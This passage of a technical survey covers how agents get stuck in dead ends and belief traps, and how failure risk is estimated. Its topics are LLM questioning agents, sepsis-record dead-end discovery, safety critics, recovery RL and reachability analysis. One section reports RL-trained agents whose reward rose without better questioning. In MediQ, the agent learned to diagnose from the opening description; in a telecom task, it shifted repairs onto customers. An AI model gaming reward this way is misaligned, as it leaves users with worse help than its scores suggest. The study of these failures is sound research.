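The cutting rules are only rough signs of a trap. In the guessing game above, 124 contradicts the feedback on 123, so T³ would end the run. But the score for 124 would separate 213 from the other two candidates, so guessing 124 is as informative as guessing 132. The preference rule also requires the true answer, so Zou and colleagues tried cutting runs when the agent's estimate had almost stopped changing, which gave scores of 44.3 to 50.7. A version that adjusted its threshold during training reached 60.3 at one setting, but only 39.7 to 44.3 at the other four. An estimate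 also stops changing when the agent has found the right answer, so this rule cannot distinguish a trap from success.

Zou and colleagues also bound the rate of false alarms. They assume that a healthy run makes progress of at least $g$ at every step, and that the measured progress has a systematic error of at most $M$ and independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of wrongly cutting a healthy stretch of $k$ steps is then at most

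$$\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(g - M - \Delta_{\min})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the margin $g - M - \Delta_{\min}$ equals $\sigma$, the bound falls below 1% at $k = 10$. With half that margin, it takes 37 steps. The bound is conservative about noise, since the exact normal probability for the larger margin is already below 1% at $k = 3$. Its assumptions about the agent are much less conservative, because a sensible question can draw an uninformative answer, and a healthy run does not progress at every step. The bound also covers only a single stretch of $k$ steps, while a long run contains many, and it does not account for traps that the rule misses.

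### Reward that rises without better questions

A similar trap can form during training. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how informative an agent's questions were and how well it used the answers. In one task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. As training went on, the reward rose and the agent used the answers a little better, but its questions became no more informative and sometimes got worse.

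To find out where the extra reward came from, they replaced every answer from the patient with "unknown". The untrained model's accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.5%, and the trained model's from 61% to 55.5%, so the trained model was more accurate without any answers than the untrained model was with them. Training had taught the agent to diagnose from the opening description. It had also made the agent keep to its first judgment more consistently, raising a measure of this from 78.7 to 92.8.

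An agent that is weak at either asking informative questions or using the answers has trouble improving at the other. A good question earns a reward only if the agent uses the answer, and the agent can learn to use answers only if its questions produce informative ones. Zou and colleagues call the resulting stagnation information self-locking. When they kept the questions the same but used a stronger method to process the answers, informative questions correlated much more closely with reward.

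While both skills are weak, each training update can provably improve them only in proportion to their current levels, which makes escape slow but not impossible. If that limit is 1% per update, a tenfold improvement takes at least 230 updates.

Their remedy, AREW, marks each question as informative or uninformative, for instance by whether the user revealed anything new. It then shifts credit within the run without changing the reward. In a run with two informative and three uninformative questions, each informative one gains $\lambda/2$ in advantage and each uninformative one loses $\lambda/3$, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the correction. The method can treat belief updates the same way, based on whether the agent's confidence in the right answer rose.

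AREW improved 27 of 28 results. With PPO and Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3 on one version of preference estimation and from 21.3 to 42.3 on a hard troubleshooting task. The size of the gain is uncertain, because reversing 10% of the marks at random cut the 80.3 to 40.0, but reversing 20% cut it only to 65.0.

Self-locking also appeared in a telecoms customer-service benchmark. With ordinary PPO, the agent increasingly told the customer what to repair and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but not those where the agent had to make the repair itself. After the same 70 training steps, AREW had raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

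### Writing the belief down

Both of these remedies act during training. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system, PoS, that tries to detect and correct a trap while the agent is working. The agent keeps a written belief about the relevant objects, their states and their relationships. The belief also lists the remaining gaps, either facts the agent has yet to learn or changes it has yet to make. A separate check compares every update to the belief with the evidence.

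PoS looks for traps in the last eight belief updates. It calculates a health score,

$$H = 1 - \max_X\left[P_X \cdot \max(S, R)\right],$$

where $X$ is the type of gap. $P_X$ is the share of gaps of that type that have stayed open since the start of the window, $S$ is the share of updates without progress, and $R$ measures how often the belief returns to an earlier state. A score of 0.25 or less counts as a trap. If every gap has stayed open and six of the eight updates brought no progress, the score is exactly 0.25. An unfinished task does not trigger the alarm as long as the agent keeps making progress and does not go round in circles.

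After an alarm, PoS adds an instruction that depends on the pattern. An agent that repeats an ineffective action is told to stop, one that goes in circles is told to break the cycle, and one that drifts is told to return to the open gap. On all four benchmarks, this worked better than a general request to recover.

On RCA-100, a set of 103 software failures to diagnose, Luo and colleagues found at least one trap in 74% of runs with the model Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3. Yet Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate, with 51.5% of its diagnoses fully correct against 49.5%, a difference of only two cases. Given how many more of its runs contained traps, Kimi-K3 might have been expected to be much less accurate.

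Part of the explanation is that PoS helps a trapped agent recover, so an alarm does not mean the run will fail. A run without an alarm can also end badly, so the trapping rate, which measures stalling, is a poor substitute for accuracy. In diagnostic tasks, PoS counts any sufficiently large change in confidence as progress, even a change towards the wrong answer. An agent that quickly settles on a wrong diagnosis and submits it will never trigger the alarm. Other failures come from missing knowledge. On a medical benchmark, many wrong diagnoses came after the agent had received the right information but could not interpret it.

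PoS achieved the best overall result on all four benchmarks with each of three models. On simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.7-Plus from 62.7% to 88.8%, but without trap detection and recovery, the rate was 73.1%. On RCA-100, removing them lowered the score by 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Maintaining the written belief takes many tokens, though. With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per RCA-100 case, five times as many as an agent that simply rereads its history.

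Traps may also be detectable without a written belief. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks a model's internal activations from turn to turn to find where failing runs diverge from successful ones, and uses this to decide when to intervene.

### Whether a belief trap is really absorbing

By definition, an agent can never leave a belief trap region, but the 2025 proof by Zou and colleagues shows only that the potential does not fall on average while it is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold and the current potential are both 6. If the next turn takes the potential to 2 with a probability of 20% and to 8 otherwise, the expected potential rises to 6.8, but the agent can still leave the region. The limit on how much an answer can help is another weak point, because feedback in number guessing is exact and one answer can rule out every number but the right one.

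A belief is truly absorbing when it leaves out the right answer, giving it a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the evidence at every later step, so even perfect updates cannot correct the belief, and the agent needs a new hypothesis. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) addresses this with a program that runs around a language model. The program keeps an explicit belief, chooses the questions expected to be most informative, and adds new possibilities when the existing ones prove insufficient.

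The proof also applies only to a fixed model with a fixed way of updating its belief. Training can change both, and outside help can change the outcome within a single run. In one RCA-100 case, Kimi-K3 could not tell whether an inventory service was slow because of its database or its own processing. After 22 steps, PoS detected a trap and prompted the agent to look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The agent made little progress for three more steps, then checked processor activity, revised its belief and submitted the correct diagnosis, with no change to the model's weights.

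Kimi-K3 had a detected trap in 76 of the 103 runs and gave the correct diagnosis in 53, so it was correct in at least 26 runs with a detected trap. Many trapped agents may also recover without help. Kimi-K3 solved 48 cases without trap detection and recovery. If it entered traps equally often in that setting, it recovered unaided in at least 21 runs.

Restarting an agent without its earlier conclusions can help show whether its belief is at fault. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70–90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes carried over from the model's earlier replies, and notes that models do better when they receive all the information at once. An evaluator can therefore give a new copy of the agent the questions and answers collected so far, but none of the old agent's conclusions. If the new copy succeeds much more often than continuations of the original run,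 the old belief was the obstacle. If it fails just as often, the evidence may be too thin, the model may lack the knowledge or skill, or the task may have reached a dead end. Repeating the test with a stronger model, and then with more evidence, helps separate these causes.

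## Estimating the chance of failure separately from the reward

The most direct way to measure an agent's chance of failure is to run many continuations from a saved state, but a hospital patient can't be returned to an earlier state. The alternative is to learn the chance of failure from recorded runs. A critic trained on the task reward is poorly suited to this because its estimate combines failure with everything else the agent gains or loses. For example, in the 20-state corridor with a discount of 0.9 and a penalty of 62, the patrol and the shortcut are both worth about 10, although the patrol never fails and the shortcut always does.

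Step-wise scores have the same weakness. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) studies robots that choose from several candidate actions. It proves that two candidates can be equally likely and have the same local reward and cost even though only one leaves any chance of a safe success, so a rule that uses only those local numbers cannot distinguish them.

### A value that counts only failures

Fatemi and colleagues build a second task on top of the original one, with the same states, actions and probabilities but a different reward. They call the method dead-end discovery:

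1. Drop the task reward.
2. Give -1 for a step that enters a failure state and 0 for every other step, including one that ends the run successfully.
3. Set the discount factor to 1, so that a failure counts the same however far away it is.
4. Learn the optimal action value of this new task, $Q_D^*(s,a)$.

Every run now has a return of -1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected return is minus the probability of failure. The optimal policy minimizes this probability, so $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable chance of failure after action $a$. In a dead end this chance is 1 for every action, so every action has a value of -1. In any other state, at least one action has a value above -1, because some policy has a chance of avoiding failure.

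The Bellman equation splits the lowest chance of failure into three parts:

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a).$$

$F_D$ is the probability that the action leads straight to a failure state, and $P_D$ is the probability that it leads to a dead end. $M_D$ is the probability that the agent reaches a state that is neither, makes the best choices from then on, and still fails. Suppose the guard robot's shortcut leads into the corridor 30% of the time and otherwise into a yard from which even the best route fails 10% of the time. Then $F_D = 0$, $P_D = 0.3$ and $M_D = 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, so the value of the shortcut is $-0.37$.

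In the original corridor, patrolling has a value of 0, because the robot can patrol forever. The shortcut and every corridor state have a value of -1, whether the corridor has 2 states or 50. With a discount of 0.9, the shortcut into a 20-state corridor would have a value of only -0.12, the same as an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure.

A state with a value of -1 is a dead end, while from a state with a value of 0, the best policy never fails. States with values in between carry a risk of failure that no policy can remove. A program can compute these values exactly if it has a complete model of the problem. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) does this for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. It defines a state as safe if some policy has a failure value of zero there, and finds these states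 by repeating Bellman updates until the values converge.

Without a model, the agent still has to learn the values, and removing the discount does not speed up bootstrapping. But a dead end leads only to other dead ends and failure states, so its value does not depend on the rest of the environment or on which actions the agent chooses there. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this makes learning what to avoid a much smaller problem than learning the best policy. Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, told MIT News that learning what to avoid also takes less data.

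### Capping risky actions

The security condition of Fatemi and colleagues limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous action. If an action leads to a failure state or a dead end with a probability of at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with a probability of at most $1-\lambda$. Checking this directly would require a list of all dead ends, but the value provides a shortcut. Since $-Q_D^*$ is never smaller than $F_D + P_D$, a policy meets the condition if

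$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

In the original corridor, the cap on the shortcut is 0, so the robot never takes it. In the version with the yard, the cap is 0.63. This is slightly stricter than the 0.7 that the condition requires, because the value also includes the risk in the yard.

The rule tolerates some errors in the learned values. If training has lowered the value of dead ends to -0.9 instead of -1, the policy can still choose a fatal action up to 10% of the time. Starting a table of values at -1 prevents this, but then the agent treats every untried action as fatal until it has evidence otherwise.

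In their 2019 paper, Fatemi and colleagues used such a cap to keep exploration out of dead ends during training, and tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, among other tasks. The cap helps with exploration, but it does not make a whole run safe. The agent can still choose an action with a 10% risk of failure on 90% of steps, which gives it a 99% chance of failing within 50 steps. In very dangerous states, the caps can also add up to less than one. If each of two actions has at best a 30% chance of avoiding failure, the caps add up to only 0.6, and no policy can satisfy both.

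### The matching value for rescue

The same construction with a reward of +1 for a successful ending, and 0 otherwise, gives $Q_R^*(s,a)$, the highest achievable chance of success. It is 0 for every action in a dead end, and 1 for at least one action in every rescue state. If the guard robot has a 4% chance of docking after each patrol step, the patrol state is a rescue state, because a robot that keeps patrolling will eventually dock. The shortcut has a rescue value of 0.

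If every run ends in success or failure, the highest chance of success is one minus the lowest chance of failure, so in theory one value is enough. The second value adds information when runs can go on forever. A robot locked in a harmless room looks safe because its failure value is 0, but its rescue value is also 0 because it can't succeed. In practice, Fatemi and colleagues train a separate network for each value and raise a flag only if both values cross their thresholds, so an error in one network is less likely to cause a false alarm.

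*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) uses an undiscounted value of this kind to score each step of a robot's plan by the probability of reaching the goal before a failure. This lets the robot learn from both failed and successful demonstrations. However, the value describes the search process that produced the plans, so another policy might still succeed where the value is zero.

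### The Life-Gate test

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the method in Life-Gate, a grid world where they knew the true dead ends. The agent sees only its coordinates and can move in four directions or wait. In one part of the grid, a drift pushes it right 40% of the time, whatever action it chooses. In the dead-end zone, it moves right with 70% probability at each step and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate.

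The researchers learned both values in a table and stopped training before the values had fully converged. Thresholds of -0.7 for the failure value and 0.7 for the rescue value separated the dead ends from most other states. Some dead ends at the edge of the zone had not yet reached the threshold, and the rescue value in one corner was wrongly low. A looser failure threshold of -0.2 served as an early warning, which is useful because the states next to the zone may be the last ones where turning back is possible.

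### Flags in sepsis records

The main study used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

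A single set of measurements shows little about how a patient's condition has developed, so the researchers used a recurrent neural network to compress all measurements and treatments so far into a state summary of 64 numbers. Because they trained the network to predict the next measurements, the summary may lose details that affect survival but barely change those measurements.

Two more networks estimated the failure and rescue values from this summary. Because deaths were rare, the researchers added two final steps from patients who had died to every training batch of 64. This gives the networks enough examples of death to train on, but it also raises the estimated risk in similar states, so the outputs are not well-calibrated probabilities.

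A red flag required a failure value of at most -0.25 and a rescue value of at most 0.75. Fatemi and colleagues judged each state by the median over the 25 treatments instead of the best one, because the best estimate may be an error for a treatment that doctors rarely gave. With these thresholds and the median, a red flag is a much weaker condition than a dead end. It means that a typical treatment has an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, whereas in a dead end every treatment leads to certain death. The researchers also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test data, so the error rates are probably too low.

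The following shares of test patients had red flags from both networks:

| Time before the end of the record | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 hours | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
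| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Few survivors had red flags, so a flag is strong evidence that a patient will die. If 9.6% of patients die, as in the full dataset, then about nine in ten of the states flagged at 24 hours belong to patients who died. For flagged treatments, the share is about two in three. But the method misses most deaths, since 78% of the patients who died were not in a flagged state even four hours before the end.

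The flags also don't behave like true dead ends, which a patient could never leave. Of the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for eight hours or more at some point, but only 13.9% had one throughout their last eight hours, so many of the long flags must have cleared before death.

For 151 patients with enough data before and after the first red or yellow flag (yellow used the looser thresholds of -0.15 and 0.85), Fatemi and colleagues found that the estimated values turned downwards 4 to 8 hours before the flag. Fluids and vasopressors increased sharply at the same time, so the values dropped before the flag but not before the doctors responded. This supports a narrower claim than the researchers' statement that the values reveal a deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinical interventions. In one case that they describe in detail, the staff intubated the patient at step 4, before the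 value dropped between steps 5 and 6. A first flag also did not mean certain death, since 77 of the 151 patients survived.

### Whether a death was avoidable

Showing that a patient was in a medical dead end requires knowing what would have happened under every other treatment, but the records cover only the treatments that doctors chose. If all 40 patients in a similar condition received the same treatment and died, we can conclude that this treatment rarely works for that condition, but we can't tell whether another would have worked. The network still estimates a value for each alternative by extrapolating from other patients.

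Doctors also choose treatments according to how ill the patient is. They give high doses of vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, so a network's estimate of the drug's effect can reflect the severity of the illness instead. Fatemi and colleagues found a large gap between the estimated value of the treatments given and that of the best five of the 25, and suggest that better treatments were available. They argue that the survivors and non-survivors did not differ from the start, because both groups had similar values and organ-failure scores before the first flag. But groups with similar averages on the recorded measurements could still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

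Deaths in the data are also hard to interpret. The study uses the last recorded point of each patient who died, which can come after staff have disconnected life support or the patient has asked to stop treatment. In one case, the family asked for comfort care only and the patient died shortly afterwards. The record cannot show whether further treatment would have worked.

Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead ends or using them to withhold care, and they did not test the method on data from another hospital. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* similarly concludes that researchers have mostly used such models to generate hypotheses and that bedside use is still a long way off.

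### When an average hides rare disasters

Suppose one action always earns 9, while another earns 10 in 99% of runs and -90 in the rest. Both earn 9 on average, but the average over the worst 10% of runs is 9 for the first action and 0 for the second. This measure is the conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of runs averaged.

The problem also occurs in work on clinical agents that question a patient before acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports several failures, including better average performance that concealed worse results on rare, high-consequence cases. Its patients are simulated and follow fixed rules, so the best policy is known and the deterioration can be measured, but the results are not evidence about real care.

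*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) applies CVaR to dead-end discovery. Its networks estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and flags depend on that distribution's CVaR. A conservative penalty during training keeps the networks from overestimating the value of actions missing from the data. In 10,000 runs of Life-Gate with two deliberately poor policies, the new method raised flags three steps earlier on average than the original.

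They then tested both methods on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the hospital database. The new method gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average and had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original (0.5 is chance level). However, warnings also came earlier by a similar margin for survivors, for whom they were false alarms.

The worst-case average itself cannot explain the higher AUROC. In dead-end discovery, each run returns either -1 or 0, so the whole distribution depends on one number, the probability of failure $p$:

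$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

With exact estimates, using CVaR is therefore equivalent to raising the alarm at a lower chance of failure. In Life-Gate, Killian and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the threshold to -0.5, which corresponds to a 5% chance of failure. For the original method they used -0.15, or a 15% chance, so one would expect the CVaR method to raise the alarm earlier. The AUROC covers all thresholds, so any improvement in it must come from more accurate learned estimates.

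Their comparison supports this. Adding only the conservative penalty to the original method raised the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.769. Learning the distribution without the penalty gave 0.774, and combining the two gave 0.791. Someone who already uses the original method could get most of the improvement from the penalty alone. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims, and their AUROC measures how well the flags predict death, not whether anyone could have prevented it.

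### Failure under the current policy or the best one

Many robotics methods use a safety critic, a learned estimate of the chance of failure under a particular policy $\pi$. With $c = 1$ for a failure and $c = 0$ otherwise, it learns

$$Q^\pi_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\, Q^\pi_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi.$$

Apart from the sign and the discount, the safety critic differs from dead-end discovery only in that the next action $a'$ comes from the policy $\pi$, including any mistaken actions. For the guard robot that takes the shortcut with a probability of 1% per step, an undiscounted safety critic therefore gives both the patrol and the corridor a failure probability of 1, as the absorbing Markov chain does, and so fails to distinguish them.

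Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, noticed a related problem with old training data. If the data include runs by an early, random policy, a cautious action can look dangerous merely because that policy followed it with reckless ones. They therefore trained the critic on runs by a policy that rejects any action whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is above a threshold. While learning to run faster, a simulated four-legged robot fell in about 5% of runs with the critic and about three times as often without it.

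*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* estimates the chance of failure under the best policy instead of the current one. It builds on Recovery RL, a 2021 method in which a recovery policy takes over whenever a safety critic rates the task policy's action as too risky. That critic estimates the chance of failure under the task policy. The paper compares this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are deadly and never learns to drive on them. With an instructor who can take the wheel in time, the beginner could keep practising.

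A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot's patrol route includes a landing at the top of a staircase. The robot can stay on the landing safely, but its untrained policy steps off half of the time, which is an immediate failure. With a safety discount of 0.9, the cost value of the landing under this policy satisfies

$$V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V,$$

so $V$ is about 0.91. The first state of a 10-state corridor is a true dead end, but its cost value is only $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, because the failure is further away. A threshold low enough to catch the corridor also forbids the landing. For the best recovery policy, the landing has a value of 0 and the corridor still has 0.39, so any threshold in between separates them correctly.

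The paper proves that in deterministic environments where every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, every dead end has a cost value of at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H-1}$, compared with zero for safe states under the best recovery policy. Blocking all actions with a cost value of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H}$ or more then keeps the agent out of dead ends. This threshold becomes very small when dead ends are long. With a discount of 0.9 and $H = 50$, it is about 0.005, so a tiny error in the critic can misclassify a state.

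The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas, and any violation ended the run. The new method, DEA-RRL, learned its critic and recovery policy from two million recorded steps and then kept both fixed while the task policy trained. Each entry below gives the average reward and the rate of violations over 500 test runs:

| Task | No safety mechanism | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
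|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | 2.8; 4.3% | 2.8; 3.8% | 2.9; 2.3% |
| Changing obstacles | 17.4; 51.9% | 7.5; 0% | 20.8; 1.8% |
| Point robot | 12.6; 75.3% | 1.2; 7.8% | 14.1; 3.5% |
| Car | 16.7; 73.0% | 1.8; 4.3% | 15.4; 9.1% |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0; 90.8% | 7.0; 22.0% | 7.0; 4.8% |

DEA-RRL's clearest advantage over Recovery RL is in reward, which was 8 to 12 times as high for the car and the point robot. The safety results are mixed. The car had twice as many violations with DEA-RRL, and the four-legged robot had 706 violations during training with DEA-RRL and 546 with Recovery RL. The researchers also added each critic and its recovery policy to task policies that had trained without them. For the point robot, Recovery RL replaced 55% of the task policy's actions and DEA-RRL replaced 28%, which fits the argument that a critic of the task policy blocks many safe actions. But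 DEA-RRL also trained its critic differently, and a version of Recovery RL trained similarly was much less cautious than the original, so the choice of which policy the critic evaluates does not explain the whole difference.

The older type of critic is still in use. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) compares its own world-model critic, which predicts future steps, with a Recovery RL critic that measures failure under the current policy. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) instead takes a maximum over actions. It alternates between evaluating an edited driving policy and improving its actions at states where recovery is not yet complete, and proves that this converges to the largest set of states from which some edited policy can recover.

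### Conservative critics

An estimate for the best recovery policy can instead understate the risk of failure. It uses the lowest estimated risk among the actions in each state, so it has the same optimistic bias as a DQN, and a single untested action can make a dead end look recoverable.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) counters such errors by training the critic to overestimate risk. An added training term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous than familiar ones. The agent draws up to 100 actions, rejects those above a risk threshold and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest estimate. On simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier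 methods, with similar or better reward.

Failures still occurred when the researchers set the allowed failure rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training and has to see some failures to learn from. They also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure after each policy update:

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

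Here $\chi$ is the allowed failure rate, $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the change in risk. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the risk added by the update, where $\delta$ is the permitted change in the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, that fraction is 0.14, and the factor in front of the brackets multiplies it by 100 to give 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless $\Delta$ is about 0.14 or more. The bound shows why overestimating the risk helps, but the experiments are better evidence of how much it helps.

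The critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues still evaluates the current policy, so its deliberate caution adds to the false alarms described above. This makes it better suited to avoiding accidents during training than to finding exactly which states are dead ends. A single cautious estimate also doesn't distinguish evidence of danger from a lack of evidence. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, separates the two by setting one threshold for the estimated risk and another for the critic's uncertainty.

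### Recovery policies that fail

Even a correct estimate of the chance of failure under the best possible recovery policy can mislead if the agent's own recovery policy is mediocre. The agent may fail in states from which the best policy would recover. *SafeExplorer* (2026) measured this gap by running the recovery policy from states that a trained task policy had reached. The recovery policy succeeded in 97–100% of cases on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Go1, but in only 70–91% on a third, Ant.

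If each recovery succeeds 91% of the time, ten independent recoveries in a row all succeed only 39% of the time. At a 70% success rate, that drops to 3%. On Ant, Recovery RL and two other methods all failed to learn the task and fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times in training. SafeExplorer attributes this to a feedback loop in which the task policy relies on the recovery policy, keeps returning to dangerous states and never learns to avoid them by itself.

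The alternative is to evaluate the recovery policy the agent will actually use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable only if a given backup controller can, with high probability, return the system to a region where it can stay safe. A state that fails this check may still be recoverable with a better controller. That possibility matters less when the agent is deciding whether to take the next step, because it can only use the backup controller it has.

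## Scoring a path by its worst moment

A chance of failure doesn't show how narrowly a safe run avoids failing, or how badly a doomed run will end. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, measures both. It needs a safety margin $g(s)$, a number that is negative in failure states and zero or more everywhere else, such as a car's distance from a wall. The score of a path is its lowest margin, and the score of a state is that of the best path from there:

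$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A state that has not failed yet but has a negative score is a dead end, because every policy will reach a failure from there. States with a score of zero or more form the viability kernel. Some papers reverse the signs, so a positive score means danger.

The braking car described earlier has a score of $d - v^2/10$ at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the margin is still 30 but the score is -10. At 10 metres per second and the same distance, the score is 20.

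Summing the margins along a path can hide a failure. Twenty steps with a margin of 1 and a failure at -1 add up to 19, but the lowest margin is -1 however many good steps come first. A large enough penalty for failure also corrects the sum, as work on safe value functions shows, but unlike the lowest margin, the penalty must be adjusted for the time to failure.

The method takes its name from a partial differential equation that the score satisfies in continuous time. Classical programs solve this equation on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional problem has 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one has a trillion, so larger systems need a learned estimate.

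### Why the update needs a discount

The score has its own Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of the sum. For deterministic systems it is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}.$$

Suppose the guard robot can patrol forever with a margin of 1. The equation for the patrol state is then $V = \min(1, V)$. The correct value is 1, but every lower number also satisfies the equation, so a critic that starts at -5 will stay there.

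Bootstrapping is certain to find the right answer if every round of updates shrinks the largest error by a fixed factor. Such an update is called a contraction, and it has only one solution. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the discounted equations that have this property. The best known comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

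$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}.$$

The equation for the patrol state now has only one solution, 1. With a discount of 0.9, an estimate that starts at -5 comes within 0.6 of that solution after 22 rounds. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned scores against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

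### When a dead end looks safe

The discount brings back the problem of distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 everywhere in the corridor and -1 at the failure. The discounted score $k$ steps before the failure satisfies $V_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}$ with $V_0 = -1$, so

$$V_k = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

At a discount of 0.9, this is positive at least 7 steps away, and at 0.99, at least 69 steps away. The entrance to a longer corridor therefore looks safe even with a perfect critic.

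The safety filter of Eisele and colleagues, which adds up rewards, also had a threshold of 69 steps. The two calculations agree because the margin in the corridor never rises, so the minimum is always the next state's score. The discounted score then becomes a weighted average of future margins, in which many good steps can again outweigh one fatal step.

It helps if the margin shrinks before the failure. If it falls evenly from 1 to 0.05 over a 20-state corridor before dropping to -1, the discounted score at 0.9 is negative from 12 steps before the failure instead of 6. Raising the discount towards 1 during training also helps, since the discounted score approaches the true one. But if the discount stops below 1, a dead end can still look safe from far enough away.

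For tasks that only require avoiding failure, the discounted score can only err by being too high. When the agent must also reach a target, the error goes the other way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) shows that, for any discount factor, its discounted equation never overstates the set of states from which the agent can reach the target safely. The computed set may leave out a state just because it is far from the target, but if the values are exact, it never includes a dead end.

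### Learning from longer stretches of a run

A critic still has to learn the discounted score, even where its exact value is negative, and one-step updates pass information about a failure back only one state at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the lowest margin over a random number of recorded steps, $n$, which averages $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$. The update also includes the critic's estimate at the end of those steps, but only with probability $\delta^n$. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the score becomes exact as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so accuracy and convergence no longer depend on the same parameter.

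With $\lambda = 0$, the average update is the same as that of Fisac and colleagues with a discount of $\delta$. With both numbers at 0.99 and no limit on the length of the recordings, the score in the corridor works out as

$$V_k = 1 - 2 \times 0.99^k\,(1 + 0.01k),$$

which turns positive at 167 steps instead of 69. The blind spot moves further away but doesn't disappear.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They based the margin on the robot's height and posture and, in one task, also on its distance from thrown balls. They trained all critics in simulation and also applied them to recordings of the real robot. The first figure in each entry is the time left before the failure when the warning came, as a share of the time from the start of the run to the failure. The second is the share of doomed states that the critic rated as safe.

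| Task | One-step discounted update | λ-Reachability | Trained on the lowest margin of each full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22%; 49% | 99.98%; 0.2% | 99.99%; 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 22%; 60% | 98%; 6% | 99%; 3% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 23%; 60% | 99%; 6% | 99.7%; 2% |
| Real robot, pushed | 62%; 45% | 81%; 20% | 84%; 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14%; 72% | 74%; 31% | 80%; 23% |

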